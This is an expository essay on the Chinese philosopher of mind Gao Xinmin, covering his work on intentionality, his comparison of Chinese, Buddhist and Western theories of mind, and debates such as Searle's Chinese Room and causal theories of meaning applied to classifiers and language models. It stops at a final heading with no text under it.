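# Gao Xinmin on machine consciousness and the philosophy of artificial intelligence

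## Gao Xinmin's career and the introduction of Western philosophy of mind to China

Gao Xinmin (高新民) is a Chinese philosopher of mind and a professor at Central China Normal University in Wuhan. Philosophy of mind studies what minds are, what it takes to have one, and how beliefs, pains and wishes relate to the brain and the body. Gao writes in Chinese on Western theories of mind, on ideas of mind in Chinese and Buddhist thought, and on artificial intelligence. Whether a machine could have a mind is a question about artificial intelligence, but most of the terms for answering it come from the other two fields.

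Gao works at the university's Centre for Mind and Cognition (心灵与认知研究中心), the affiliation given in *中国心灵哲学的“心理多主论”* (Gao 2016), an article on the Chinese idea that mental life has several governing subjects. *自我研究的“现象学转向”与自我悖论新解* (Wang 2020), a study of the self by an associate professor at the centre, places it within the university's School of Marxism. This setting may explain some of Gao's vocabulary. *“同一性危机”与叙事自我论* (Gao and Lu 2019) discusses a Western theory that the self and its persistence over time rest on narrative. Gao and Lu conclude that identity is a "dialectical unity" of sameness and difference, using a stock phrase of Chinese Marxist philosophy.

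A major state grant supported Gao's comparative work. In 2012 China's National Social Science Fund, which finances research in the humanities and social sciences, invited scholars to bid on a list of topics that included a comparative study of Eastern and Western philosophy of mind (National Social Science Fund 2012, topic 17). The project (东西方心灵哲学及其比较研究, number 12&ZD120) supported Gao's 2016 article and also produced *佛教心灵哲学重构之我见* (Gao and Hu 2018), a paper on how to reconstruct the Buddhist philosophy of mind that Gao wrote with Hu Shuizhou, a doctoral student at the centre.

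### The books and their problems

Gao's books provide the Western side of the comparison. *现代西方心灵哲学* (Modern Western Philosophy of Mind) presents the field as a whole. *心灵哲学* (Philosophy of Mind) is an anthology, which lets readers follow arguments as their authors set them out instead of relying on summaries. Other books cover narrower subjects: *意向性理论的当代发展* (The Contemporary Development of Theories of Intentionality), *心灵与身体* (Mind and Body), and *意向性与人工智能* (Intentionality and Artificial Intelligence).

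For newcomers to this literature, the most misleading technical term is intentionality (意向性), the property a mental state or symbol has of being about something. The belief that rain is coming, for example, is about rain. The word has little to do with doing things on purpose. An intention to take an umbrella has intentionality, but so do the belief that rain is coming and the hope that it will hold off.

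The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, claiming that all mental states have it and nothing else does. He also saw that thinking about something, unlike an ordinary physical relation, seems to require only that the thinker exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both of them exist, yet a person can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. This difference is a large part of why philosophers find it hard to fit thought into a world of physical relations.

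Words and pictures are about things too, but perhaps in a lesser way. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because the shopper means it to be, and to someone who cannot read it is just ink marks. The shopper's own thought of milk does not seem to depend on a reader in the same way. Philosophers call the aboutness of the list derived and that of the thought original. The American philosopher John Searle emphasized this difference. McIntyre's *Searle On Intentionality* explains that, for Searle, speech acts derive their intentionality from mental states, which have it intrinsically. Not everyone accepts that there is an original kind, but much of the argument about computers depends on it.

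To naturalise the mind is to explain it in terms that the natural sciences accept, such as causes, information and biological function. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age because each year's growth adds one, not because anyone decided that they should. A philosopher who wants to naturalise intentionality hopes to explain in a similar way, through causal links between rain and the brain, how a belief can be about rain. Crane (2007), in *Intentionality*, a review of a collection of essays, recalls that twenty years earlier this was more or less the established research agenda, set largely by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. It aimed for a physicalist theory, which had to appeal to causal relationships.

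Mistaken beliefs are a problem for philosophers who explain what a belief is about by its causes alone. If a neighbour's sprinkler hits the window, a person indoors may believe that it is raining. The sprinkler caused the belief, but the belief is about rain, and these philosophers have to explain why it isn't about sprinklers.

Gao uses "naturalise" more broadly than Fodor's circle did. In the 2016 article, Gao credits Zichan, a statesman of the sixth century BC, with beginning to naturalise the soul, because Zichan explained it through qi (气), the fine stuff or energy that many Chinese thinkers believed all things came from. Gao calls the theory of qi a Chinese scientific theory. In this broader sense, an explanation can be naturalistic even if a physicist today would not accept it, so readers of Gao's work have to check which sense of the word is meant.

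In *Seventy Years in Philosophy of Mind*, Horgan places functionalism among the major developments of a period whose most prominent positions all share a naturalistic outlook. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so different materials could realise the same state. Similarly, one clock may run on a spring and another may use a quartz crystal, but both are clocks because they keep time. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and avoid whatever hurt it. This description does not mention nerve cells, so if it is correct and complete, a machine could in principle be in pain.

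In *心智哲学的历史嬗迭与当代发展*, a history of the philosophy of mind, Cheng (2019) calls functionalism the mainstream theory but complains that functionalists have not faced what Cheng considers the core problems of the mind, intentionality and the felt qualities of experience.

Those felt qualities, which philosophers call qualia (感受性质), make up phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste a lemon. A person with a heavy cold can bite into a slice, know that it is lemon and grimace at the acid, but miss most of the flavour. Part of the experience is missing even though knowledge and behaviour are more or less intact. Gao and Hu describe qualia as a recent discovery that Western philosophers of mind still dispute. Crane observes that in the Fodor years people tended to assume that the study of intentionality was separate from the study of consciousness. If they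 were right, "could a machine have a mind?" is at least two questions, and a machine might have intentionality without consciousness, or consciousness without intentionality.

Gao and Hu also ask how broad a definition of mind should be. On what they call the liberal standard, anything that can receive and process information has a mind. They object that a mousetrap would then have one. They treat the opposite standard, which admits only human minds and only states that have intentionality, as too narrow. The mousetrap is a good objection to the crude liberal standard but a weaker one to functionalism. Functionalists require much more than a single response to a single stimulus. On their view, a belief has to interact with other beliefs and with desires, and a mousetrap has none of these other states.

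### From presenting to comparing

Gao's dated articles move, though unevenly, from Western theories towards comparison. In 2014 he was still writing about a Western dispute. *意向性本体论地位问题的折中解答* (Zhang and Gao 2014) surveys the debate over whether intentionality is real. Eliminativists think that it is not, and that talk of beliefs and desires will be abandoned, as talk of witches was. Realists think that people really do have states that are about things. Zhang and Gao find difficulties on both sides and end by favouring a newer compromise, which keeps what was plausible in the older views and adds ideas of its own.

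In the 2016 article, Gao turns to Chinese thought, starting from the claim that China has its own philosophy of mind, which scholars had earlier disputed. Gao considers the subject urgent because foreigners had started to write about it. Gao mentions research on the words for mind in the *Book of Songs*, an ancient collection of poetry, and the Indian scholar K. R. Rao's comparison of Chinese, Indian and Western views. Gao acknowledges that Chinese scholars had also written a great deal, but mostly on the mind as something to cultivate in order to live well. They had paid too little attention to topics on which Western philosophers could respond, such as intentionality, meaning and personal identity. Gao thus takes the agenda from Western philosophy of mind and judges Chinese texts by what they can contribute to it.

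The Buddhist paper works the same way, as Gao and Hu openly say. In their view, some readers misread Buddhism by applying the framework of analytic philosophy so strictly that hardly any Buddhist philosophy of mind is left, while others do so by counting every Buddhist remark about the mind as philosophy. They want a middle course, with a "standard" framework that still leaves room for what is unique to Buddhism.

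One result is their treatment of the self. Most people feel that they have an inner "I" that stays the same and is in charge. On Gao and Hu's reading, Buddhist writers ask how people come by this feeling before asking whether such an "I" exists. Having an idea of the self does not prove that the self exists, since people can also think about God, who may not exist, and Anna Karenina, who does not. The Buddhist answer traces the feeling to a deep layer of mind (末那识, or *manas*) that continually mistakes another, constantly changing layer for a fixed self. Gao and Hu say that Western researchers now generally start from the feeling too. Wang, at the same centre, recommends this order for studying the self in general.

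In the paper, Gao and Hu make the bolder claim that Buddhists discovered kinds of mental phenomena that Western philosophers have missed, and they argue that these deserve attention if qualia do. The parallel is weaker than they suggest. Anyone with a lemon can check whether it has a taste, but by their own account some of the Buddhist discoveries appear only to people far advanced in meditation, and the means of observing them belong to buddhas and bodhisattvas. The reports may still be true, but a philosopher outside the tradition has little evidence for them except the texts, and would want some independent reason to add these phenomena to an inventory of the mind.

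Gao continued to present Western theories after this. In their 2019 article, Gao and Lu credit narrative theories of the self with moving the subject forward, then add their own view that a person's identity lies in the continuity of a bodily and mental life. By 2024, Gao's ambition to do more than present Western theories had become explicit. In *西方心灵哲学的最新发展、瓶颈问题与国际学术攻关中的中国担当*, Gao (2024), who has done much of the tracking and reviewing of other people's research, urges Chinese philosophers not to content themselves with such work and to help solve the problems on which Western philosophers are stuck.

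The titles suggest that Gao's work on artificial intelligence belongs with his work on Western theories, rather than forming a third stage after those theories and the comparison. *意向性与人工智能* connects AI to intentionality, which is also the subject of another of Gao's books and of the 2014 article with Zhang. In the Buddhist paper, the mousetrap is the only device whose mind comes into question. The first difficulty that intentionality raises for machines is the one about the shopping list. A computer stores and rearranges symbols, but those symbols may be about milk only because somebody reads them that way.

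## Whether a machine's symbols can mean anything to the machine

Gao's book *意向性与人工智能* (Intentionality and Artificial Intelligence) appears from its title to address this question, but no openly available summary or review found so far gives its conclusion. Zhang and Gao's 2014 article discusses intentionality in general. The compromise they favour has several versions, all of which, according to them, rest on a new reading of words like "substance" and "existence". Someone might hold, for example, that beliefs exist, but not in the way that stones do. The abstract does not mention machines. Other Chinese philosophers do link intentionality to machines. For example, Yang and Xiang's *Intelligence Diversity and the Theory That Robots "Have No Mind but Intelligence"* (2021) calls the lack of intentionality a bottleneck for AI.

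### Searle's Chinese Room

The best-known argument that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it is Searle's, from 1980. Some AI researchers were then claiming that their programs understood English. Roger Schank's group at Yale, for instance, had programs that could answer a few questions about what happened in a restaurant. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer has a mind because of its program. He did not object to using computers only to simulate and study the mind.

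His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shape and order alone.
2. Minds have content. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form does not suffice for content.
4. So running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

The "paper machine" that Alan Turing described in 1948 illustrates what "formal" means here. Turing wrote out a chess program as instructions for a person, who could follow them without knowing the rules of chess or even that a game was going on. The same program could run on silicon chips or, in principle, on buckets of water. Most people will grant that thoughts have content, in that they are about things, though an eliminativist of the kind Zhang and Gao discuss would not.

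Searle uses the Chinese Room to support the remaining claim, that form does not suffice for content. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he imagines himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in strings of characters that, unknown to him, are questions in Chinese. He follows the book and passes out other strings, which are good answers. The people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese. But Searle doesn't understand any Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.

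This conclusion is narrower than people often assume. Searle thinks that brains are machines and that brains think, so he accepts that a machine can think. He denies that a program could be enough by itself. He later widened the argument. The 1980 version was about understanding a language, but in 2010 he described the argument as having shown that a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support the wider claim. Somebody could hold that a program produces understanding without consciousness.

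### The system and the robot

Perhaps the most common reply, according to Searle, is that the man in the room is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the book, the boxes and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could in principle memorise the book, do all the work in his head and walk outdoors. He would then be the whole system, he argued, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

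Searle needs to show that nothing in the setup understands Chinese, but he has shown only that *he* doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland notes that parts of our brains solve the equations for catching a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them if asked. David Cole, another critic, imagines the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anybody understands the questions, it is somebody else, with other memories and opinions, and we can't learn anything about that person from Searle's ignorance. None of this proves that such a person exists, and the physicist Roger Penrose finds the idea of a disembodied understanding, attached to the man's work but unknown to him, very implausible. But Searle set out to show that no such person could exist, and memorising the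 book does not show that.

Defenders of the robot reply concede more to Searle. They agree that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means, since people learn what hamburgers are by seeing, making and eating them. So they propose giving the computer cameras, wheels and arms and letting it learn as a child does. Xie and Han (2024), in *基于意向性视域下的人工智能符号主义与联结主义探究*, likewise want more interaction between machines and their surroundings.

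Searle replied that a camera only delivers more symbols. If a ticker tape in the corner of the room printed digits that happened to come from a video camera, and the book were extended to cover them, the man would have more work to do but would learn nothing more about hamburgers.

In 1980 Fodor agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but he disagreed with him about robots. Fodor thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs. Searle's man sitting in the robot's head was simply the wrong connection, and one wrong connection doesn't show that every connection would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were.

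### What a language model can learn about tables

A language model that learns only from text has no camera or arms, so its symbols seem less likely than the robot's to mean anything to it. In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, the linguist Yuan Yulin (2025), of the University of Macau and Peking University, argues that the model is indirectly connected to the world through the people who wrote the text. Yuan says such a model is less like the Chinese Room than like Plato's cave, where prisoners who have seen only shadows on a wall give them names.

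Yuan's main example is the table. He picked 33 sentences from the first 500 containing the word 桌子 in a Chinese corpus. From these a reader can learn that tables are made of wood, stone or iron and have legs and sometimes drawers. People eat, write and play mahjong at them, and dogs wait underneath for crumbs. A person who hits their head on a table gets a bump, and knocking the table may make a vase on it fall and break. Readers need this sort of knowledge to understand some of the sentences properly. In one, eight men "sit on a table", meaning on seats around it. In another, a man who sits "on the table" and drinks straight from the spout of a wine jug is probably on the table itself. Yuan expects that thousands of such sentences would give a model nearly everything people know about tables.

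Yuan also argues that language models must have learned most of the meaning of language as well as its form, because they mostly get the content right. A model that had learned only the form should get the content wrong most of the time. In his view, nobody with a translation manual but no knowledge of the world could answer the questions that ChatGPT answers.

In Searle's story, though, the man's book contains whatever program would produce the right answers, not just a translation manual. If that program needs a model of the world, the book includes one, and the man can't read that either. Searle already assumed the answers would be good, so more good answers cannot refute his argument.

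The Chinese Room gets much of its intuitive force from the picture of symbols being manipulated without regard to what they stand for, and Yuan's examples do weaken that picture. In one, which Yuan repeats from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, a model learned from text alone to place purple closer to blue than red is in its internal coding of colour words. The relations among the symbols match relations among the colours.

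Yuan concedes that the match is approximate and sometimes distorted. He reports a 2024 test in which GPT-4 predicted how everyday actions, such as boiling water, change the state of things, and was right only about 60% of the time. That model is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Yuan also makes a concession about feelings, which will probably last longer. He largely agrees with Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who had argued that a model producing "I am hungry" is only producing a likely string of words and not reporting anything, since it has no body and no low blood sugar. He adds that a model can still learn from text that hunger makes the stomach rumble and the limbs shake, that food ends it, and that it can kill. He compares this to a person blind from birth who learns in conversation that grass is green.

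### A cow on a dark night

So a causal chain runs from tables, through writers, to the model's word "table". But the chain also includes the writers' keyboards, and the word isn't about keyboards. Fodor's gap remains because it is still unclear which connections give a symbol its meaning.

Mistakes like the one about the sprinkler make the gap easier to see. A woman walking home on a dark night sees a cow in a field and thinks "horse". If causes alone determined what a thought meant, hers would mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and she would have been right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Three well-known attempts to naturalise intentionality deal with it differently. Zhang and Gao's abstract mentions none of them, so there is no verdict from Gao to report.

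Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), began with natural signs such as tree rings. A state indicates horses if, in the relevant conditions, it occurs only when a horse is there. Indicating is not enough for meaning, because meaning allows for mistakes, and a tree with a misleading number of rings hasn't made one. For Dretske, a state means horse when it has the *function* of indicating horses. It can acquire that function through learning, when it comes to control the animal's behavior because of what it indicates. A state can fail at its function, as a diseased heart can fail to pump. The woman is mistaken because a cow has set off a state whose function is to indicate horses.

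It is less clear why the state's job should be to indicate horses rather than horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights. If she learned from horses in daylight, her state fitted both descriptions equally well. In an earlier book, Dretske had said that what counts is what the state indicated while she was learning. Fodor objected that a cow wandering past on a dark night during the lessons would also have set the state off, so even then the state did not strictly indicate horses.

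Fodor's own theory, which he set out in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later refined, doesn't rely on functions or learning. Horses cause "horse" thoughts, and so do some cows. Fodor proposes that the cow link depends on the horse link and not the other way round. If horses didn't cause "horse" thoughts in a person, cows on dark nights wouldn't either, because a cow causes the thought only when the person mistakes it for a horse. If cows stopped fooling the person, horses would still cause "horse" thoughts. This asymmetric dependence makes the thought mean horse, so having it in response to a cow is a mistake.

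This seems to describe the case correctly, but critics complain that it may do no more than that. The natural explanation of why the links depend on each other in this way is that the thought already means horse. If so, the dependence results from the meaning and can't be what creates it. Fodor thought it was enough to state a sufficient condition for meaning in terms that didn't mention meaning, and left open what might bring the condition about.

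In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan looked at how a creature uses a state, whereas Dretske had looked at what triggers it. Suppose the woman's "horse" thoughts lead her to fetch a halter. A horse was there on the occasions when this worked and helped to keep her thinking this way. The thought means horse because its use could succeed only if a horse was there. On the dark night, her thought still means horse, so it is mistaken, and the halter she fetches does not fit the animal.

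An advantage of Millikan's theory is that it allows unreliable signals to have meaning. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others of danger, and most of the slaps may be false alarms. They still mean danger, because diving for cover helps only when there is danger. But the theory also has an implication that many philosophers find hard to believe. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by pure chance, an exact double of a person. The double has no history of selection or learning, so on Millikan's view it has no thoughts at first, even though it talks just like the original.

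### The classifier's mistake

Suppose an image classifier is shown a photograph of the same cow at night. The classifier is a neural network. People have labelled thousands of photographs "horse", "cow" and so on, and training has adjusted the numbers inside the network until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. For this photograph, it outputs "horse". That is a mistake by our standards, and the question that matters for Gao's subject is whether it is a mistake by any other standard.

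The network resembles one of Dretske's learners in some ways. Training strengthened the connections that lead to the "horse" output because that output went along with horses. But no working classifier meets the strict test for indicating, since classifiers usually make some errors even on their training pictures. The output may also have gone along with something other than horses. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that had learned to recognise horses partly from a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

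Fodor's test is easier to run on a classifier than on a person, because engineers can change the links. They can add night-time cows to the training set and check that horses still produce "horse". They can also retrain the network to stop responding to horses and see whether night-time cows stop producing "horse" too. If both happen, the dependence is asymmetric and the output means horse. If the network relied entirely on the tag, horses would produce "horse" only because they came with the tag, so the output would mean the tag, and missing untagged horses would not be an error. The test doesn't depend on who built the network or why. Machines can therefore meet Fodor's standard for meaning fairly easily, and anyone who feels that meaning requires more has a reason to doubt the theory.

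On Millikan's theory, a classifier by itself has only derived intentionality, like the shopping list, and better training won't change that. A person reads the label and uses it. If the label is wrong, that person's purposes suffer, but nothing goes wrong for the network. Similarly, when Gao and Hu's mousetrap closes on a pencil, it fails only by the standard of whoever set it. Children also learn "horse" from adults who correct them, so the labellers' role may prove little by itself, but a child goes on to do things with the thought.

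Suppose the network sits inside a farm robot that fetches halters, and that further training keeps whatever settings get halters onto horses. The robot now uses the output itself, and those settings were kept because horses were there. When it tries to halter a cow, it fails by a standard that comes from its own history. This makes the robot reply stronger than it was in 1980. Searle was right that a camera supplies only more symbols, but a body also gives the symbols a use that can fail. Lavazza (2018), in *Human Beings and Robots*, holds that a smart robot shows a naturalised kind of intentionality but probably has no consciousness. Someone could still reply that the engineers chose the goal of haltering horses, so the standard is theirs. Many human goals came from evolution, which has no purposes, and philosophers disagree about whether that difference matters.

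Searle could accept all this about the robot without changing his mind. If he were back in its head, working through his book while the halters go on and off, some of the symbols he handles might now mean horse on Millikan's theory, but he would still have no idea that they had anything to do with horses. The theory would settle what the symbols are about without anyone grasping what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Searle's insistence that someone must grasp the meaning to his view that understanding involves consciousness, a view Horgan shares. But we credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words without first finding out what, if anything, it is like for them to hear one.

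## What Gao counts as a mind, and whether a machine could have one

In the 2024 article, Gao recommends that philosophers first examine mental phenomena as fully as they can, without missing any kinds, least of all the typical ones. They should then work from these cases towards the essence of mind, or what makes all of them mental. This would guard against definitions based on too few cases. For example, a philosopher who began by studying adults doing arithmetic might conclude that to have a mind is to calculate, a definition that would include pocket calculators but exclude toddlers and dogs. The final step is to reform the concepts themselves. Gao believes that philosophers lack the words for some of what they have to describe, and calls for a "conceptual revolution" to supply better categories.

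The order matters because a definition that comes first also determines what philosophers go on to study. Someone who defines the mind by intentionality, for instance, has little reason to look closely at a bad mood that isn't about anything in particular, and so never considers it as evidence against the definition.

Collecting mental phenomena involves a circularity, though, because a philosopher must already have some idea which phenomena are mental. The sensible solution is to start with undisputed cases and revise from there, but those cases all come from living animals. If every animal in the sample has a metabolism, the survey alone can't show whether metabolism is part of what a mind is or just a trait the sample happens to share. Whether a machine could have a mind would depend on the answer. Gao's abstract does not mention machines or explain how to choose the sample.

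### The heart-mind and the rest of the body

Gao's 2016 article is a survey of the kind he recommended eight years later, but limited to Chinese thought. Gao begins by asking whether mental life has an owner and, if so, whether it has only one. He says Western philosophers assume a single master. Chinese philosophers sometimes call the heart the master too, but Gao thinks they generally accept several: the heart, two kinds of soul, spirit and the self, each with its own origin, makeup and duties. This is the plural-subject view (心理多主论). Gao leaves the self for another paper.

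The contrast with the West is too simple. Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and thought they could conflict. But the Chinese list is longer, and many Chinese writers placed the parts in different organs.

The first member is 心 (*xin*), the ordinary word for the heart, which Chinese thinkers also used for what thinks and decides. Translators often write "heart-mind". Gao calls it the most used and most abused word in Chinese philosophy. He separates its meanings by looking at how people used it, a method he credits to both Western analytic philosophers and ancient Chinese ones. Its broad sense, which came late, covers everything mental. Gao says ancient China had no word for the mental as a whole. In its narrow sense, the heart-mind is one member among several. The *Guanzi*, an early collection of political and philosophical writings, likens it to a ruler whose officials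 are the eyes, ears and other openings of the body.

Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century Confucian philosopher, gave what Gao considers an advanced account of how the heart-mind perceives. The account relies on qi and principle (理), the form that makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Qi gathers into a body, principle joins it, and the body can then perceive, much as a fire flames up when it is fed fat. On Gao's reading, the mind is therefore something the finest qi in the body does, as giving light is something a fire does, rather than a separate thing inside the body. Gao identifies Zhu Xi's "perception" (知觉) with what Western philosophers call consciousness or awareness.

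Zhu Xi also thought that the qi inside a person was the same as the qi outside, just as the water in a carp's belly is the water of the river. He therefore had to explain why rivers and stones don't perceive, and he said that grass, wood and stones received muddy qi while people received clear qi. Gao counts this as naturalising the mind, but does not mention that the explanation is incomplete. Zhu Xi would need some way to tell clear qi from muddy qi other than by checking whether the thing that has it perceives. Otherwise, saying that something perceives because its qi is clear adds little to saying that it perceives.

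Gao finds the deepest account of what the mind depends on in the work of Wang Fuzhi, a seventeenth-century philosopher. Wang held that the heart-mind's powers are spread through the five organs of traditional medicine (heart, liver, spleen, lungs and kidneys) and depend on the senses. Without eyes it can't tell colours apart, without ears it doesn't know sounds, and without hands and feet it has nothing to command. If one organ fails, the mind is already impaired. Gao concludes that for Wang the mind depends on the whole body and is not a function of the brain, and he calls this a typical theory of embodied mind. Embodied theories, which became prominent in the West in the late twentieth century, hold that the body helps make a mind possible and doesn't merely contain it.

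Wang's examples don't fully support Gao's conclusion. A blind person cannot see colours but may reason well, so losing an organ can remove one ability and leave the others. Kidney failure is a better example for Wang, because waste builds up in the blood and the patient may become confused. But dialysis often clears the confusion, so the mind seems to have needed the kidneys only for a job that a machine can also do. The mind's dependence on an organ therefore doesn't by itself show that only an organ could do that job.

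Gao also finds Chinese thinkers who held that the mind extends beyond the body. Part of the evidence is a line in the *Book of Rites* that separates an "outer heart" from an "inner heart". Gao compares this idea with Western theories of extended mind, on which a notebook that someone relies on constantly could be part of that person's memory. The comparison seems strained, because the ancient commentator Gao cites explains "outer heart" as applying one's heart to outward things, and people can attend to a notebook without any of their mind being in it. Huang Honggang, a follower of the sixteenth-century philosopher Wang Yangming, is a closer match. Huang denied that knowing and intending could stand apart from the things of the world. Gao compares the mind on this view to a mathematical function, since it exists only in a relation between the knower and what the knower meets.

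### Souls, essence and spirit

The *hun* and *po* (魂魄) are closer to the English word "soul" than to "mind". In popular belief they could outlive the body as ghosts. In Gao's reading, philosophers gradually gave them ordinary mental functions. Kong Yingda, a seventh-century scholar, attached the *po* to the body and the *hun* to its qi. He took a newborn's cry and its sense of cold or hunger as signs that it has a *po*, while the *hun* is the awareness it acquires little by little. For Zhu Xi, by contrast, the *hun* plans and weighs things up, and the *po* remembers, sees and hears. As evidence, he said that the *po* weakens in old age and people become deaf, dim-sighted and forgetful.

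This is a reasonable observation about which abilities tend to fade together, but it doesn't show that one thing is responsible for all of them, since hearing and memory could decline for separate reasons. Chen Yingning, a twentieth-century Daoist writer, used better evidence to place the souls' controls in the brain. He compared general anaesthesia to turning off a house's main switch, and a local anaesthetic to cutting one branch of the wiring. His comparison fits badly with the older view, in several of the Daoist and medical texts Gao quotes, that the *hun* lives in the liver and the *po* in the lungs.

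The next group consists of qi, essence (精) and spirit (神). Qi is usually physical, but in everyday Chinese the word also refers to states of mind, such as temper (脾气, literally "spleen qi"). In the *Yellow Emperor's Inner Classic*, an ancient medical work, anger makes qi rise, joy loosens it and brooding knots it. Gao treats some of these states as mental kinds that Western philosophers overlooked. He concludes that the mind has no sharp border, because things like temper are neither clearly mental nor clearly physical, or perhaps are both.

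Essence is the finest part of a thing. According to one ancient text, it makes sight clear when it reaches the eyes, hearing sharp when it reaches the ears, and thought penetrating when it gathers in the heart. The eighteenth-century philosopher Dai Zhen used a related term for an awareness that people share with animals. This awareness varies in strength, as a small flame gives less light than a large one. People can enlarge it by learning until it becomes full understanding, which animals never reach. On Dai's account, having a mind is partly a matter of degree, so a theory of what has a mind would have to cover weak awareness as well as strong.

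Gao analyses spirit more carefully than the other members of the group. Spirit is invisible and its workings are hard to fathom, but Gao says that Chinese thinkers generally treated it as a higher-order phenomenon that depends on more basic conditions, including essence, qi, blood and bodily form, rather than as an independent substance. Gao describes this dependence with the Western term supervenience (随附性). One thing supervenes on another when the first cannot change unless the second does. For example, the picture on a television cannot change unless some of its dots change. Gao says that if spirit is a subject at all, it is a higher-order one.

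Gao allows an exception that weakens this. He holds that most spirits depend on conditions, but not the "primal spirit" (元神), which Daoists tried to recover through cultivation. Supervenience alone also explains very little. Someone who knows only that television pictures depend on dots still doesn't know how a television works.

Gao comes closer to discussing phenomenal consciousness in a separate discussion of the word 灵, which can mean a bright, alert awareness. Daoist meditators described a state in which all thoughts stop and only this awareness remains. Gao compares it with what Western philosophers call pre-reflective self-awareness. For example, a person who sees a tree is also aware of seeing it, without having to inspect the experience. The comparison is plausible for ordinary experiences like this one. It is harder to check whether awareness can continue without an object, since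 the reports come from meditators who had learned to expect it.

### One master or many

The obvious next problem is how so many subjects make up one person. Gao finds four answers in the Chinese tradition.

On the first view, they are independent. The *Yellow Emperor's Inner Classic* puts spirit in the heart, the *hun* in the liver, the *po* in the lungs and essence in the kidneys. Gao compares this mind to a loose country of small states, in which the heart has perhaps slightly more power than its neighbours. Gao also includes Chen Yingning under this view. Chen matched levels of mind with levels of matter: desire with blood, the "knowing spirit" with cells, the primal spirit with atoms, and so on down to the ether. Physicists have since abandoned the ether, and Chen's list includes no mechanism linking any level of matter to its level of mind.

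Others merge some or all of the subjects. Wang Chong, in the first century, identified the *hun* with fine qi and thought that sages knew more because theirs was finer. Zhu Xi's pupil Chen Chun thought the heart-mind covered the rest, even in sleep. He observed that a sleeper seems to have nobody in charge but answers when called and wakes when startled.

A third group holds that one subject rules the others. Wang Fuzhi accepted that the *hun*, the *po*, intention and will have separate places in the body, but held that spirit directs them and is the point where they meet. Gao credits him with solving the problem of unity, which seems generous. If a person hears a bark, sees a dog and remembers being bitten, Wang can say that the hearing, the sight and the memory meet in spirit, but that doesn't explain how spirit makes them one person's experience.

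Finally, Wang Yangming and others held that the mind is one thing with many names. People call it heart-mind when they mean that it governs the body, intention when it stirs, and knowing when it is clearly aware. Wang thought that Zhu Xi had analysed the mind into fragments, and he wanted to put it back together.

This fourth answer is a problem for the plural-subject view as a description of Chinese thought in general. If heart-mind, intention and knowing are names for one thing, there is one subject, just as a woman who is a mother, a doctor and a neighbour is one person. A complete merger also leaves one subject. Only the first answer gives the subjects roughly equal standing, and the third keeps them separate but under a ruler. Gao has good evidence that Chinese writers used many words for what governs mental life and that some believed in many governors, but his own survey includes important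 philosophers who did not.

Gao concedes two further difficulties in his discussion of the *hun* and *po*. Critics may accuse the theory of an "ontological population explosion" (本体论人口爆炸), meaning that it posits too many entities. The charge is hard to dismiss because some Daoists counted three *hun* and seven *po* in each person, as well as 36,000 spirits in the body. Merging the subjects would answer the charge, but it would also remove the plurality that Gao finds distinctive.

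The other difficulty is animism, the belief that souls or spirits are present throughout nature, which Gao admits the theory contains. Some writers attributed souls to pine trees and believed that a person who became an immortal could hide in a pine or a willow. A standard that includes pine trees is even more liberal than the one Gao and Hu later rejected because of the mousetrap. Gao does not explain in the 2016 article how to keep the *hun* and *po* without attributing them to trees.

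### What Gao concludes about the Chinese theories

At the end of the 2016 article, Gao attributes to most Chinese philosophers of mind the fairly modern view that mental phenomena exist, but as properties, states or events rather than as substances, which are things that can exist by themselves. A wrinkle, for example, is a state of a shirt and can't exist without the shirt. Descartes, by contrast, thought that the mind was a substance and could exist without the body.

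Some evidence earlier in the article counts against Gao's conclusion. Gao describes the *hun* and *po* as having an obvious substance-like character, and reports that 精神, the modern Chinese word for mind or spirit, was generally taken to name a single self-contained thing. These things might still consist of qi and so differ from Descartes's immaterial soul, but a soul made of very fine qi is a small body rather than a property of one. Gao's conclusion therefore fits Zhu Xi's flame much better than it fits a soul located in the liver.

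He also claims that Chinese philosophy of mind was ahead of Western philosophy of mind until the nineteenth century. On his account, Chinese thinkers avoided a sharp split between mind and matter, did not posit mental substances, recognised embodiment, understood the mind as changing and active, and had always naturalised it, while Western philosophers came to these ideas only recently.

The Roman poet Lucretius is a serious counterexample. In the first century BC, he argued that the mind is made of very fine atoms, that wine and illness disturb it because it is bodily, and that it dies with the body. If Zichan's use of qi counts as naturalising the soul, Lucretius's use of atoms should count too. Gao is more convincing when he treats the Chinese texts as a source of neglected possibilities than when he ranks the two traditions.

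He also acknowledges that Chinese thinkers paid little attention to ideas or representations between words and things, so they had no theory of mental representation or of an inner language of thought. Those concepts are central to the Western dispute about whether a computer's symbols mean anything. He notes that Western scholars have begun to look for a Chinese theory of intentionality and that much remains to be done.

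### The missing verdict on machines

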